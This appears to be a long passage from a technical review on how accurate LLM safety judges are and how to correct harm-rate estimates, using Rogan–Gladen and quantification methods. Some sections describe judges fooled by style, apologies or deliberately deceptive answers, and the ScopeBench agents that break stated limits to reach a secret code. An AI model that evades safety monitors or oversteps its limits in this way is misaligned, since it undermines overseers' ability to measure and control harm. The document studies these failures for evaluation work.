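The paper swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless labels, giving 78% harmful instead of 22%. Its counts, which give 22%, are more believable because the paper reports fewer responses at each higher level of the labellers' five-level scale, and only the top three levels counted as harmful. If that pattern is right, at most 60% of responses could be labelled harmful. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total of 6,642 without correcting the split.

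Labelling errors probably don't explain the result. The team reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still be about 90% accurate on the balanced set. Differences in definition may explain more. The labellers counted willingness to comply, so a judge that looks for usable help would disagree with them even when it applied its own standard correctly.

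All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study is still good evidence that high agreement on ordinary responses does little to predict how a judge will handle responses to attacks. This is consistent with the poor calibration that Liu and colleagues found under jailbreaks.

### Changing the definition in the prompt

Evaluators who adopt a new definition of harm usually write it into the judge's prompt and assume the judge applies it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges, three of them built for safety work. The judges labelled users' requests, and the paper reports a similar pattern for responses.

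The team first removed the definition. Average accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, which suggests that the judges had been relying on what they had learned about safety in training. The team then tried two new definitions. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for support resources. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5% on average. Accuracy was up to 15 points lower under the new definitions.

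The judges hadn't simply failed to understand the definitions. When the team kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "A" and "B" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also followed an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, but the Claude models got 15–35% of cases wrong when the material was dangerous but unrelated to sport.

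Examples in the prompt also made little difference. On the same multilingual requests, the judges' average F1 score was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with correct ones and 0.69 with deliberately mislabelled ones.

The reported harm rate can therefore stay close to the old definition after the policy has changed. If a stricter policy made another 15% of responses harmful and the judge changed its verdict on only 5%, the reported rate would rise by at most 5 percentage points instead of 15. Some judges adapt better than others, and Alloula and colleagues cite a smaller study in which some of the four judges followed a simple change from a strict definition to a lenient one. An evaluator can check a particular judge by labelling a few dozen responses whose status the new policy changes.

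### Other languages

In a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that language-model judges differed materially from human experts in several of these languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A large amount of text is available in Japanese, so having plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.

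The judges in *When Safety Speaks a Language* agreed well with human labels in every language checked, but the samples contained far more harm than ordinary traffic does.

Few researchers have studied how judge errors vary by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing papers and found 650 that mentioned language-model judges. Only 33 of them used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings (those involving languages with little text to train on), and just four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity. The survey also found that most studies relied on a single judge. This is a problem because people are most tempted to use an automated judge for languages in which expert annotators are hard to find.

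### Long conversations and agents

*A Coin Flip for Safety* covers single responses. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its judge has to read a record of everything the agent did. Harm may depend on how steps relate, such as when an agent looks up private data and later puts it in an email.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes another joint test by government institutes, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, averaged across languages. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

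If a judge disagrees with human labels on 23% of cases, its harm rate can differ from the human-labeled rate by at most 23 percentage points. The rates would match if the judge were too lenient as often as it was too strict. Here it was lenient more often, which would make the agents look safer than they were. The true disagreement may be larger than reported because the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts while labeling.

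The evidence about ordinary long conversations is weaker. Many judges in *AICompanionBench* often flagged harmless companion chats, but that alone doesn't show whether length caused the errors. Judging a long record piece by piece isn't an easy solution, because false alarms add up across the pieces as they do across repeated attacks.

### Style without substance

*Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it misses, by up to 0.24. An increase that large would lower the example judge's sensitivity from 90% to 66%. On a test set where half the responses were harmful, the judge would then flag 34.5% of responses as harmful instead of 46.5%. A developer could mistake this 12-point drop for an improvement in safety when only the style had changed.

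Politeness can have an even stronger effect when a judge compares two responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

Style can also make harmless responses look harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* showed this with replies that promised to help but gave nothing useful. Other studies cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to harmful knowledge, and that many supposedly successful attacks produced invented or useless instructions. Panfilov and colleagues found that models sometimes fool safety classifiers with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately deceptive.

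Whether such an answer counts as a false alarm depends on the definition of harm. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have called many of these answers harmful because the model appeared to comply. Under a definition that also required the instructions to work, StrongREJECT's precision would have stayed at 22% or fallen.

People can also mislead judges on purpose, so error rates measured on ordinary responses may not hold for text written to fool them.

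### New judges and old judges

A judge's errors can change even when the material stays the same, because the company behind the judge has replaced the model. The effect was small when Jev's developer updated it and very large at MagicSchool AI. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models from the systems it attacked partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Commercial judges carry the same risk, and a team that isn't told about an update may not know that it needs to measure the error rates again.

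Evaluators can avoid silent updates by keeping one copy of a judge with downloadable weights, but that copy becomes outdated as language changes. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2025, later than most of their judges' training data. A reader couldn't tell whether a request was safe without knowing the new term. The judges' average F1 score was 0.57.

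Adding a short explanation of each term raised the score by an average of 0.06. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.19 for Cohere's Command A to a slight loss for Qwen3. Explanations could keep an old judge usable for longer, but somebody has to notice the new slang first. They also change what the judge reads, so the evaluator would have to measure the judge's error rates again.

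## Correcting a count of flags with measured error rates

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate on the material being judged can estimate the true harm rate from the share flagged. The method comes from disease screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived an adjustment that epidemiologists still use.

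### Solving for the true rate

The correction starts from the formula for the share flagged:

p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ

Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by Se − FPR gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

θ = (p − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

The numerator removes the floor of false alarms, and the denominator corrects for the flattened slope above it. For the example judge,

θ = (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%

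The correction recovers the total number of harmful items without identifying which flags are wrong. It works at any true rate of harm, as long as the judge's sensitivity (Se) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same, so an evaluator can measure both on a labelled sample that contains far more harm than real traffic does.

The answer depends heavily on getting the false positive rate right:

| Assumed Se | Assumed FPR | Corrected harm rate |
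|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 3% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 4% | −0.15% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity (Se) barely changes the estimate, but a one-point error in the false positive rate (FPR) either doubles it or makes it negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio of the two effects for a related method, and the same ratio applies here. An error in Se has θ / (1 − θ) times the effect of an equal error in FPR, where θ is the harm rate. At a harm rate of 1%, an error in FPR therefore shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in Se.

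### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Evaluators only ever have estimates of Se and FPR. Lee and colleagues separate the uncertainty that comes from the judged items from the uncertainty that comes from the labelled sample. Suppose the judge gives verdicts on n items, and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful items to measure its error rates. Then the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

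[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se − FPR)²

Each term in the square brackets is the ordinary sampling variance of one measured share, multiplied by how strongly that share affects the result. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. With 100,000 verdicts and 500 labelled items of each kind, the example judge's standard error breaks down like this:

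| Source of error | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|
| 100,000 judge verdicts | 0.07 points |
| FPR from 500 harmless items | 0.87 points |
| Se from 500 harmful items | 0.02 points |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 harmless items. Running the judge on another million responses would leave the standard error at 0.87 points, almost as large as the harm rate.

The simplest 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −0.7% to 2.7%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval, which relies on a similar approximation, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues instead use a version by Lang and Reiczigel, which also appears in *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in Denmark*, a national survey. Lang and Reiczigel's method adds one imaginary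 flagged item and one imaginary unflagged item to each labelled group, and about two of each to the judge's verdicts, so that a small sample with no errors isn't treated as proof of a perfect judge. It then shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

For the example judge, the corrected interval is 0 to 2.5%. An interval calculated from the raw flags alone would be 3.75% to 3.99%, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the true rate.

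### Splitting the labels

If harmless items cause most of the uncertainty, most of the labels should go to them. Lee and colleagues show that for an accurate judge the interval is shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − Se))

They suggest labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten items of each kind, to get rough error rates for this formula. For the example judge it recommends about 14 harmless items for each harmful one. With 1,000 labels, that lowers the standard error from 0.87 to 0.64 points. (The exact optimum is about 56 to 1, because the formula assumes that p is close to θ and here it is nearly four times as large. But the exact split would lower the standard error only to 0.63.)

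Nobody knows whether an item is harmful until someone has labelled it. An evaluator can use older labelled collections, but only if the judge makes errors on them at the same rate as on the new material. The evaluator can also choose items to label by the judge's verdict, but then has to correct for that selection when calculating the error rates.

### When human labels alone do better

If people are going to label 1,000 responses anyway, they could label a random sample of the population and simply report the share that is harmful. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge is better than this. With unlimited judge verdicts and a large random labelled sample, the corrected judge has the smaller variance when

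θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ)·FPR(1 − FPR) + θ·Se(1 − Se) ] / (Se − FPR)²

For judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, this gives the following ranges:

| Se and Sp | True rates at which the corrected judge wins |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

For rare harms, the judge is worth using this way only if its false positive rate is roughly below the harm rate. The example judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only when the harm rate is between about 4% and 88%. At a 1% harm rate, a random sample of 1,000 human labels has a standard error of 0.31 points, half that of the corrected judge with the same number of labels.

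In the team's tests on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Both benchmarks measure which answers people prefer, so these results don't show whether harm judges are accurate enough.

The comparison somewhat understates the judge's value, because a human-only estimate requires a new random sample every time the population changes, while measured error rates can be reused for as long as they hold. Evaluators can also combine human labels with the judge's flags, as in prediction-powered inference, which Chen and colleagues compare with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

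### Lee and colleagues' experiments

The team first simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 labels. They tried 21 true rates between 0 and 100%, with 10,000 repetitions each. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the point where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 rates.

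They then estimated how often each of six models won its comparisons on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, a tenth of the votes served as the labelled sample. Correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of splits but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

That much noise can do more harm than the bias it replaces. The team checked how often each method put the six models in exactly the right order:

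| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few labels made the ranking worse. With four times as many labels, correction helped.

### Harms rarer than the judge's errors

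Suppose a judge flags none of 300 harmless items. Its measured false positive rate is zero, but a judge with a true rate of 1% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The 95% upper confidence limit on the judge's true rate is therefore about 1%.

If the true harm rate is 0.1%, this uncertainty is much larger than the rate itself. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 1% would flag 1.09% of responses. An evaluator who assumed the FPR was zero would correct this to an estimated harm rate of 1.21%, about twelve times the true rate. To lower the upper limit on the FPR to 0.01%, a tenth of the harm rate, the judge would have to classify about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

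An unlabeled sample can also give an upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR). *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, made the worst-case assumption that every positive result was false. The share of positives is then an upper limit on the FPR, and the limit is tightest in a county with little disease and many tests. The same reasoning works for any judge that flags harmful items at least as readily as harmless ones. If a judge flags 0.2% of 100,000 conversations about cooking, its FPR on such conversations can't be much above 0.2%. But this limit doesn't apply to conversations about medicine or chemistry, where harmless material looks more alarming.

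### Lessons from antibody surveys

Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyse a survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 residents tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. After adjusting for demographics, the survey team put the infection rate at 2.5–4.2%, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases.

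The test had given 2 false positives on 401 samples known to be negative, an FPR of 0.5%. With that figure and the measured sensitivity, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the raw rate from 1.5% to 1.2%. But if the real FPR were 1.5%, the test would still have produced two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time, and at that rate all 50 positives in the survey could have been false. Gelman and Carpenter accounted for this uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8%, without the demographic adjustment.

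They also analysed a larger set of 13 specificity studies and 3 sensitivity studies, letting the error rates vary between studies. The interval's upper limit rose to 16%, because three studies are too few to show much about how low the sensitivity might be in a fourth. Stronger assumptions about how much the rates vary narrowed the interval to 0.1–2.1%. Evaluators who take a judge's error rates from other benchmarks have the same difficulty.

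A very small labelled sample can make the correction almost useless. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the HIV rate from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

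### Negative rates and silent judges

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the correction for often giving negative estimates, and also criticise the habit of treating Se and Sp as known. An estimate is negative whenever the share flagged is below the assumed FPR. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the example judge flags 3.09% of responses. If its FPR was measured on 500 harmless items, chance alone will make the estimated harm rate negative more than 40% of the time.

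Software usually replaces a negative estimate with zero, as Lee and colleagues' code does. This is sensible for a single published rate, but it biases averages upward. If the true rate were zero and the standard error were 0.87 points, half the estimates would be too high and the rest would be set to zero, so the average would be about 0.35%. An evaluator who combines many categories or months should average the original estimates, including the negative ones.

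A clearly negative estimate is also evidence that something is wrong. If a judge had an FPR of 3% on a benchmark but flags only 1% of a large sample of traffic, its FPR on that traffic can't be 3%. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a contradiction may mean the labelled sample doesn't represent the material being measured.

The correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, meaning the judge flags harmful and harmless items at nearly the same rate. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful content and 85% of harmless content. The denominator is then 0.07, so an error of one point in the share flagged moves the estimate by about 14 points. If the two rates are equal, the share flagged contains no information about harm and the formula divides by zero.

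*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of material. The paper argues that without human labels, a flag rate of zero can't put any limit on the true failure rate. This is right if the judge's sensitivity on that material is unknown, because it could be zero. If human labels had shown that the judge catches 20% of failures there, zero flags in 1,000 independent items would mean a true failure rate of at most about 1.5%.

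The paper also warns against mixing units. The sensitivity it reports describes patterns of failure, while its flag rate counts single conversation turns, so its own corrections are only rough illustrations.

### Multiplying by precision

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, requires labels only for flagged responses. The result is the share of responses that are both flagged and harmful:

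p × precision = Se·θ

For the example judge, the product is 3.87% × 23.3% = 0.90%, slightly below the true harm rate of 1%. Since Se can't be more than 1, the product is a lower bound on the harm rate.

The bound can be precise. If people label 500 randomly chosen flags, its standard error is about 0.07 points, compared with 0.87 for the Rogan–Gladen correction with twice as many labels. Labeling the flags measures the false alarms directly, instead of predicting them from a poorly known FPR. Dividing the bound by Se would then give the full rate, and a moderate error in Se changes the result only slightly. If the evaluator used 80% when the true value was 90%, the estimate would be 1.1%.

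However, the precision has to come from the same population as the share flagged. The next table uses the precision measured at a harm rate of 1% to correct the judge's counts at other rates:

| True rate | Share flagged | Actual precision | Correct lower bound | Result with a precision of 23.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09% | 2.9% | 0.09% | 0.72% |
| 1% | 3.87% | 23.3% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
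| 5% | 7.35% | 61% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

When the true rate is 0.1%, the supposed lower bound is seven times as high. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the true rate in all three rows.

Some attack success rates count an attack as successful on a goal if any one of many responses is flagged. If 22% of flags are correct and a goal has five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Multiplying the success rate by 22% would then greatly understate the attack's success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request.

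### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses whatever error rates a labelled sample produces, even when they are implausible. Shen and colleagues instead use *constrained maximum likelihood*, which finds the values of θ, Se and FPR that make all the observed data most probable, while keeping Se and FPR within set limits. Under any candidate values, a labelled item has probability θ·Se of being both harmful and flagged, and an unlabelled item has probability FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ of being flagged. The method combines all such probabilities to estimate the three values together.

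This method also uses the share of harmful items in the labelled sample, so that sample has to come from the population being measured. This is a disadvantage compared with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which works with labelled samples of any composition.

*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, an earlier version presented at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, set the limits using outside knowledge of how well judges perform. The current version sets them by calculating a 75% credible interval for each error rate from the labelled sample. Unlike outside limits, limits calculated from the same labels can't add information, so any improvement comes from excluding extreme values, which introduces some bias. The team's mathematical analysis covers fixed error rates and doesn't extend to this reuse of the labels.

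One experiment used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The constrained method had a mean squared error about 9% lower than the best comparable methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately lowered the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Since these are squared errors, the typical error fell by about 5% and 16%, which is helpful but wouldn't make an estimate based on far too few labels reliable.

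Wrong limits cause a bias that more data can't remove. With far more judge verdicts than labels, fixing the example judge's FPR at a value one point too low would raise the estimate by about 1.1 points, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### Correcting a judge that flags too much

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a correction can depend on which labelled sample an evaluator chooses. The benchmark asks AI agents to find a secret code in a web application while respecting stated limits, such as not changing who owns a support ticket. In each of the 30 tasks, an agent can reach the code only by breaking the rules, so an agent that submits the code has certainly committed a violation. If the agent doesn't submit it, a judge (Claude Sonnet 5) reads the record of its actions and decides whether any of them broke the rules.

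Only the second group needs correcting. If m is the share of certain violations and q is the share of the remaining records that the judge flags, the corrected violation rate is

m + (1 − m) × (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

To measure the judge's errors, an expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records without seeing the verdicts. Of the flagged records, 36 contained violations, and none of the unflagged ones did. The judge had wrongly flagged 14 of the 64 harmless records in the audit, or 22%. This overstates its false positive rate, because flagged records made up half of the audit but only 27% of all the records the judge had reviewed. At the audit's rates, the judge would flag 273 of 1,000 typical records, 76 of them harmless, and pass the other 727, all harmless. That gives a false positive rate of 76/803, or 9.5%, which is the figure the team used.

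An earlier set of 100 records, labelled by five people, gave a very different result. The judge wrongly flagged 9 of its 26 harmless records, or 34.6%. At least one annotator had also seen a violation in eight of those nine, so this set probably contained many borderline cases. The choice between the two figures has a large effect on the violation rates:

| Agent | Flagged by the judge (q) | Uncorrected rate | Corrected, FPR 9.5% | Corrected, FPR 34.6% |
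|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.0% | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 9.3% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With a false positive rate of 34.6%, six of the eight agents, including Opus, would have a negative corrected count for the judged records. Truncating that count to zero would leave only their certain violations. Caldwell and colleagues were right to run a new audit instead of assuming that the old error rates still applied.

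The new audit leaves some uncertainty about sensitivity too. The judge caught all 36 violations that the expert found, but finding none in a sample of 50 unflagged records is compatible with violations in up to 5.8% of all unflagged records. Since unflagged records greatly outnumber flagged ones, that many missed violations could mean the true sensitivity is as low as 82%. The team reports the uncorrected rates as its main result and the corrected ones as a check.

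For Trinity, even the audited false positive rate of 9.5% is slightly higher than the share of records flagged, so the correction reduces the judge's count of violations from 16 to zero. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every agent, which the audit was too small to test. Someone could read all 16 flagged records instead.

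## Estimating the rate when the mix of material has changed

The Rogan–Gladen correction works as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the new material as on the labelled sample. They stay the same under label shift, where harmful content becomes rarer or more common but doesn't look any different. Researchers in quantification, who estimate class shares instead of labelling single items, have developed several other methods for label shift, most of which rely on the same assumption. If the kind of content changes instead, these methods can move the estimate further from the truth.

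### Adjusting a count or an average

Suppose a judge gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. On a labelled sample where half the responses are harmful, it gives 0.9 to 90% of the harmful responses and 10% of the harmless ones, so it is calibrated there. The judge then scores new traffic in which only 5% of responses are harmful. If nothing else has changed, 14% of the new responses score 0.9, and most of those are harmless.

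Counting the high scores, a method called classify and count, gives an estimated harm rate of 14%. Averaging the scores gives 21.2%, which is even less accurate because the scores are calibrated for a harm rate of 50%.

Both methods have an adjusted version. Quantification researchers call the Rogan–Gladen correction *adjusted classify and count*, and here it gives (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 5%. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses this correction for most results based on open-ended answers. *AuAu* calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling both the test results and the labelled examples, so the margins include uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

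The adjusted average uses the judge's average score for harmful responses, m₁, and for harmless ones, m₀:

θ = (mean score − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

For the two-score judge, m₁ is 0.82 and m₀ is 0.18, so the estimate is (0.212 − 0.18) / 0.64, or 5% again. The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work. If the judge gave 0.99 and 0.01 instead, all three averages would change, but the result would still be 5%.

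### Matching the whole distribution

A count or an average reduces the scores to one number. *Distribution matching* uses all of them. The evaluator takes the distribution of scores for harmful responses and for harmless ones from the labelled sample, mixes the two in different proportions, and looks for the mixture that best resembles the scores of the new traffic. For example, a judge with a wider range of scores might have these distributions:

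| Score | Harmful responses | Harmless responses | Mixture with 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10% | 80% | 76.5% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 15% | 15.25% |
| Above 0.7 | 70% | 5% | 8.25% |

If the scores of the new traffic look like the last column, the estimated harm rate is 5%.

This method can also show that its assumption is wrong. Neither class had more than 20% of its scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so if 35% of new responses scored in that range, no mixture of the two classes would fit. The scores within at least one class must then have changed. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because changes other than a new mix can produce the same overall scores.

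### The expectation–maximisation method

An evaluator who knows neither the new harm rate nor the scores adjusted for it can estimate both with a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. The method repeatedly adjusts each score to suit the current estimate of the rate, then averages the adjusted scores to get the next estimate. According to Moreo, they designed it to update a classifier's probabilities for a new population, but quantification researchers mainly want the class share it produces along the way (here, the harm rate).

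Let θ₀ be the harm rate in the sample on which the judge is calibrated, and let θ be the current guess at the new rate. The first step recalculates every score:

s′ = s·(θ/θ₀) / [ s·(θ/θ₀) + (1 − s)·(1 − θ)/(1 − θ₀) ]

The second step averages the recalculated scores to get a new guess:

θ = (s′₁ + s′₂ + … + s′ₙ) / n

The method then returns to the original scores and recalculates them with the new guess, until the guess stops changing.

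If a judge calibrated on material that was 50% harmful gives an item a score of 0.9, and the current guess is that 5% of the new material is harmful, the harmful weight is 0.9 × 0.05/0.5, or 0.09. The harmless weight is 0.1 × 0.95/0.5, or 0.19. The recalculated score is the harmful weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is 0.09/0.28, or about 0.32.

For the two-score judge, the method has to estimate the 5% rate without being given it. It starts with θ = 50%, which leaves the scores unchanged, so the first estimate is their average, 21.2%. Adjusting the scores to that rate changes 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.1 to 0.03, which brings the average down to 12.4%. The next three estimates are 9.2%, 7.6% and 6.7%. The estimate is 5.3% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 5%.

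Real detectors show a similar drop in precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes one detector used on three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. In two pools, where 82% and 100% of items were positive, its average precision was 95.5%. In the third, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the formula for s′, predicted 17.7% from that pool's share of positives and the detector's error rates.

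### Why calibration has to come first

The expectation–maximisation method needs scores that are calibrated at θ₀ because it uses each score to measure the strength of the evidence. If an overconfident judge gives 0.99 and 0.01 to the responses that should get 0.9 and 0.1, the average score is 14.7%, and the method lowers the estimate only to 13.3%. A score of 0.99 implies such strong evidence of harm that adjusting for a lower harm rate barely reduces the score.

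If every score is 1 or 0, the formula returns the same scores whatever θ is, so the estimate stays at 14%, the share flagged. This would be a problem for the reasoning judge that Na tested, which gave 99.8% of its scores at one extreme or the other.

An underconfident judge causes the opposite error. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate falls to zero because, under the method, scores this weak imply that at least 30% of harmless responses get a high score, but only 14% of all responses have one.

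An evaluator should therefore calibrate the scores on the labelled sample before starting. Moreo lists extra rounds of recalibration among later researchers' improvements to the method.

Recalibrating the judge for the new traffic would also solve the problem, but it is as hard as estimating the harm rate. Moreo proves that a perfect solution to either task would give a solution to the other. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, their average is the harm rate. Conversely, someone who could find the harm rate of any set of responses could find it for all the responses that score 0.9, and that rate is the calibrated value for the score. The same proof covers a third task, predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data. Moreo also adapted methods from each task to the others, and the adapted methods were often competitive with the dedicated ones.

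### How the methods compare

González and colleagues tested all six methods on the Amazon reviews described earlier, with logistic regression as the classifier. They trained it on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of favourable reviews in samples of 500. Besides changing that share, they changed the mix of products by moving between reviews of books and reviews of electronics. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

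| Method | Favourable share changes by 50 points | One product category replaces the other | Share changes by 25 points, product mix by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 16.7 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Average score | 16.1 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Adjusted count | 8.8 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| Adjusted average | 3.9 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| Distribution matching | 2.9 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Expectation–maximisation | 2.7 | 15.8 | 2.5 |

In the middle column, half the reviews were favourable both before and after the change. The unfamiliar language shifted the corrected methods' estimates as if that share had changed, and expectation–maximisation went from the most accurate method to the least. The simple average was the most accurate in this case. When only half of the product mix changed and the share stayed the same, every method had an average error of three points or less, so large errors come mainly from large changes in content.

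The last column is encouraging for the corrected methods, since real changes often combine both kinds of shift. But another experiment changed the share by adding or removing only favourable reviews of books. This is like one kind of scam becoming more common while other harms stay the same. The corrected methods became less accurate than under pure label shift, while the count and the simple average became slightly more accurate by luck. With few favourable book reviews left, most favourable reviews were about electronics, and the classifier missed more of these, which offset part of its overestimate.

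Expectation–maximisation also won the 2022 LeQua competition in quantification. However, most quantification experiments create test samples by drawing positive and negative items separately in chosen proportions. This guarantees the method's assumption that the mix of items within each class stays the same across samples. Moreo cites the competition's 2024 edition as one of the few experiments that also covered covariate shift.

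The same seems largely true of newer classifiers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) applied the expectation–maximisation correction to several text datasets, including the hate speech dataset HateXplain. The correction's effect was stable across different sets of new class shares. Under moderate shift, calibration error grew by at most 1.7 points more for Jev, the commercial judge with the blind spot, than for a fine-tuned classifier.

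### Very low rates

These comparisons provide little evidence about rare harms. González and colleagues tested shares of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but none between 0% and 10%. Even when the share didn't change, their best method had an average error of 1.4 points, larger than the harm rate in many evaluations.

The adjusted count occasionally had very large errors when only 2% of the training reviews were favourable, or only 2% unfavourable. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the difference between the sensitivity and the false positive rate was below 0.05, so the correction was dividing by a number close to zero.

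False alarms remain a problem even when the estimate uses the full distribution of scores. In the distribution-matching example, 5% of harmless responses scored above 0.7. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1% and the evaluator measured that 5% share as 4.9%. An estimate from the scores above 0.7 alone would be about 0.25%, two and a half times the true rate. A judge would do better if it almost never gave some of its scores to harmless responses, but confirming this requires thousands of responses labeled harmless.

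Expectation–maximisation also converges very slowly when the harm rate is low. If the two-score judge faced a harm rate of 0.1%, each round near the end would remove less than 1% of the remaining error. A program that stopped when a round changed the estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points would stop at about 0.4%, four times the true rate. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a much smaller threshold, since extra rounds take almost no computing time.

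### Choosing what to hold fixed

For the two-score judge, the harm rate is 5% only if harmful responses look the same as before and harmless responses do too. If a score of 0.9 still meant a 90% chance of harm, the simple average would be right and the harm rate would be 21.2%. The scores are consistent with both rates, so the evaluator has to choose which assumption to make.

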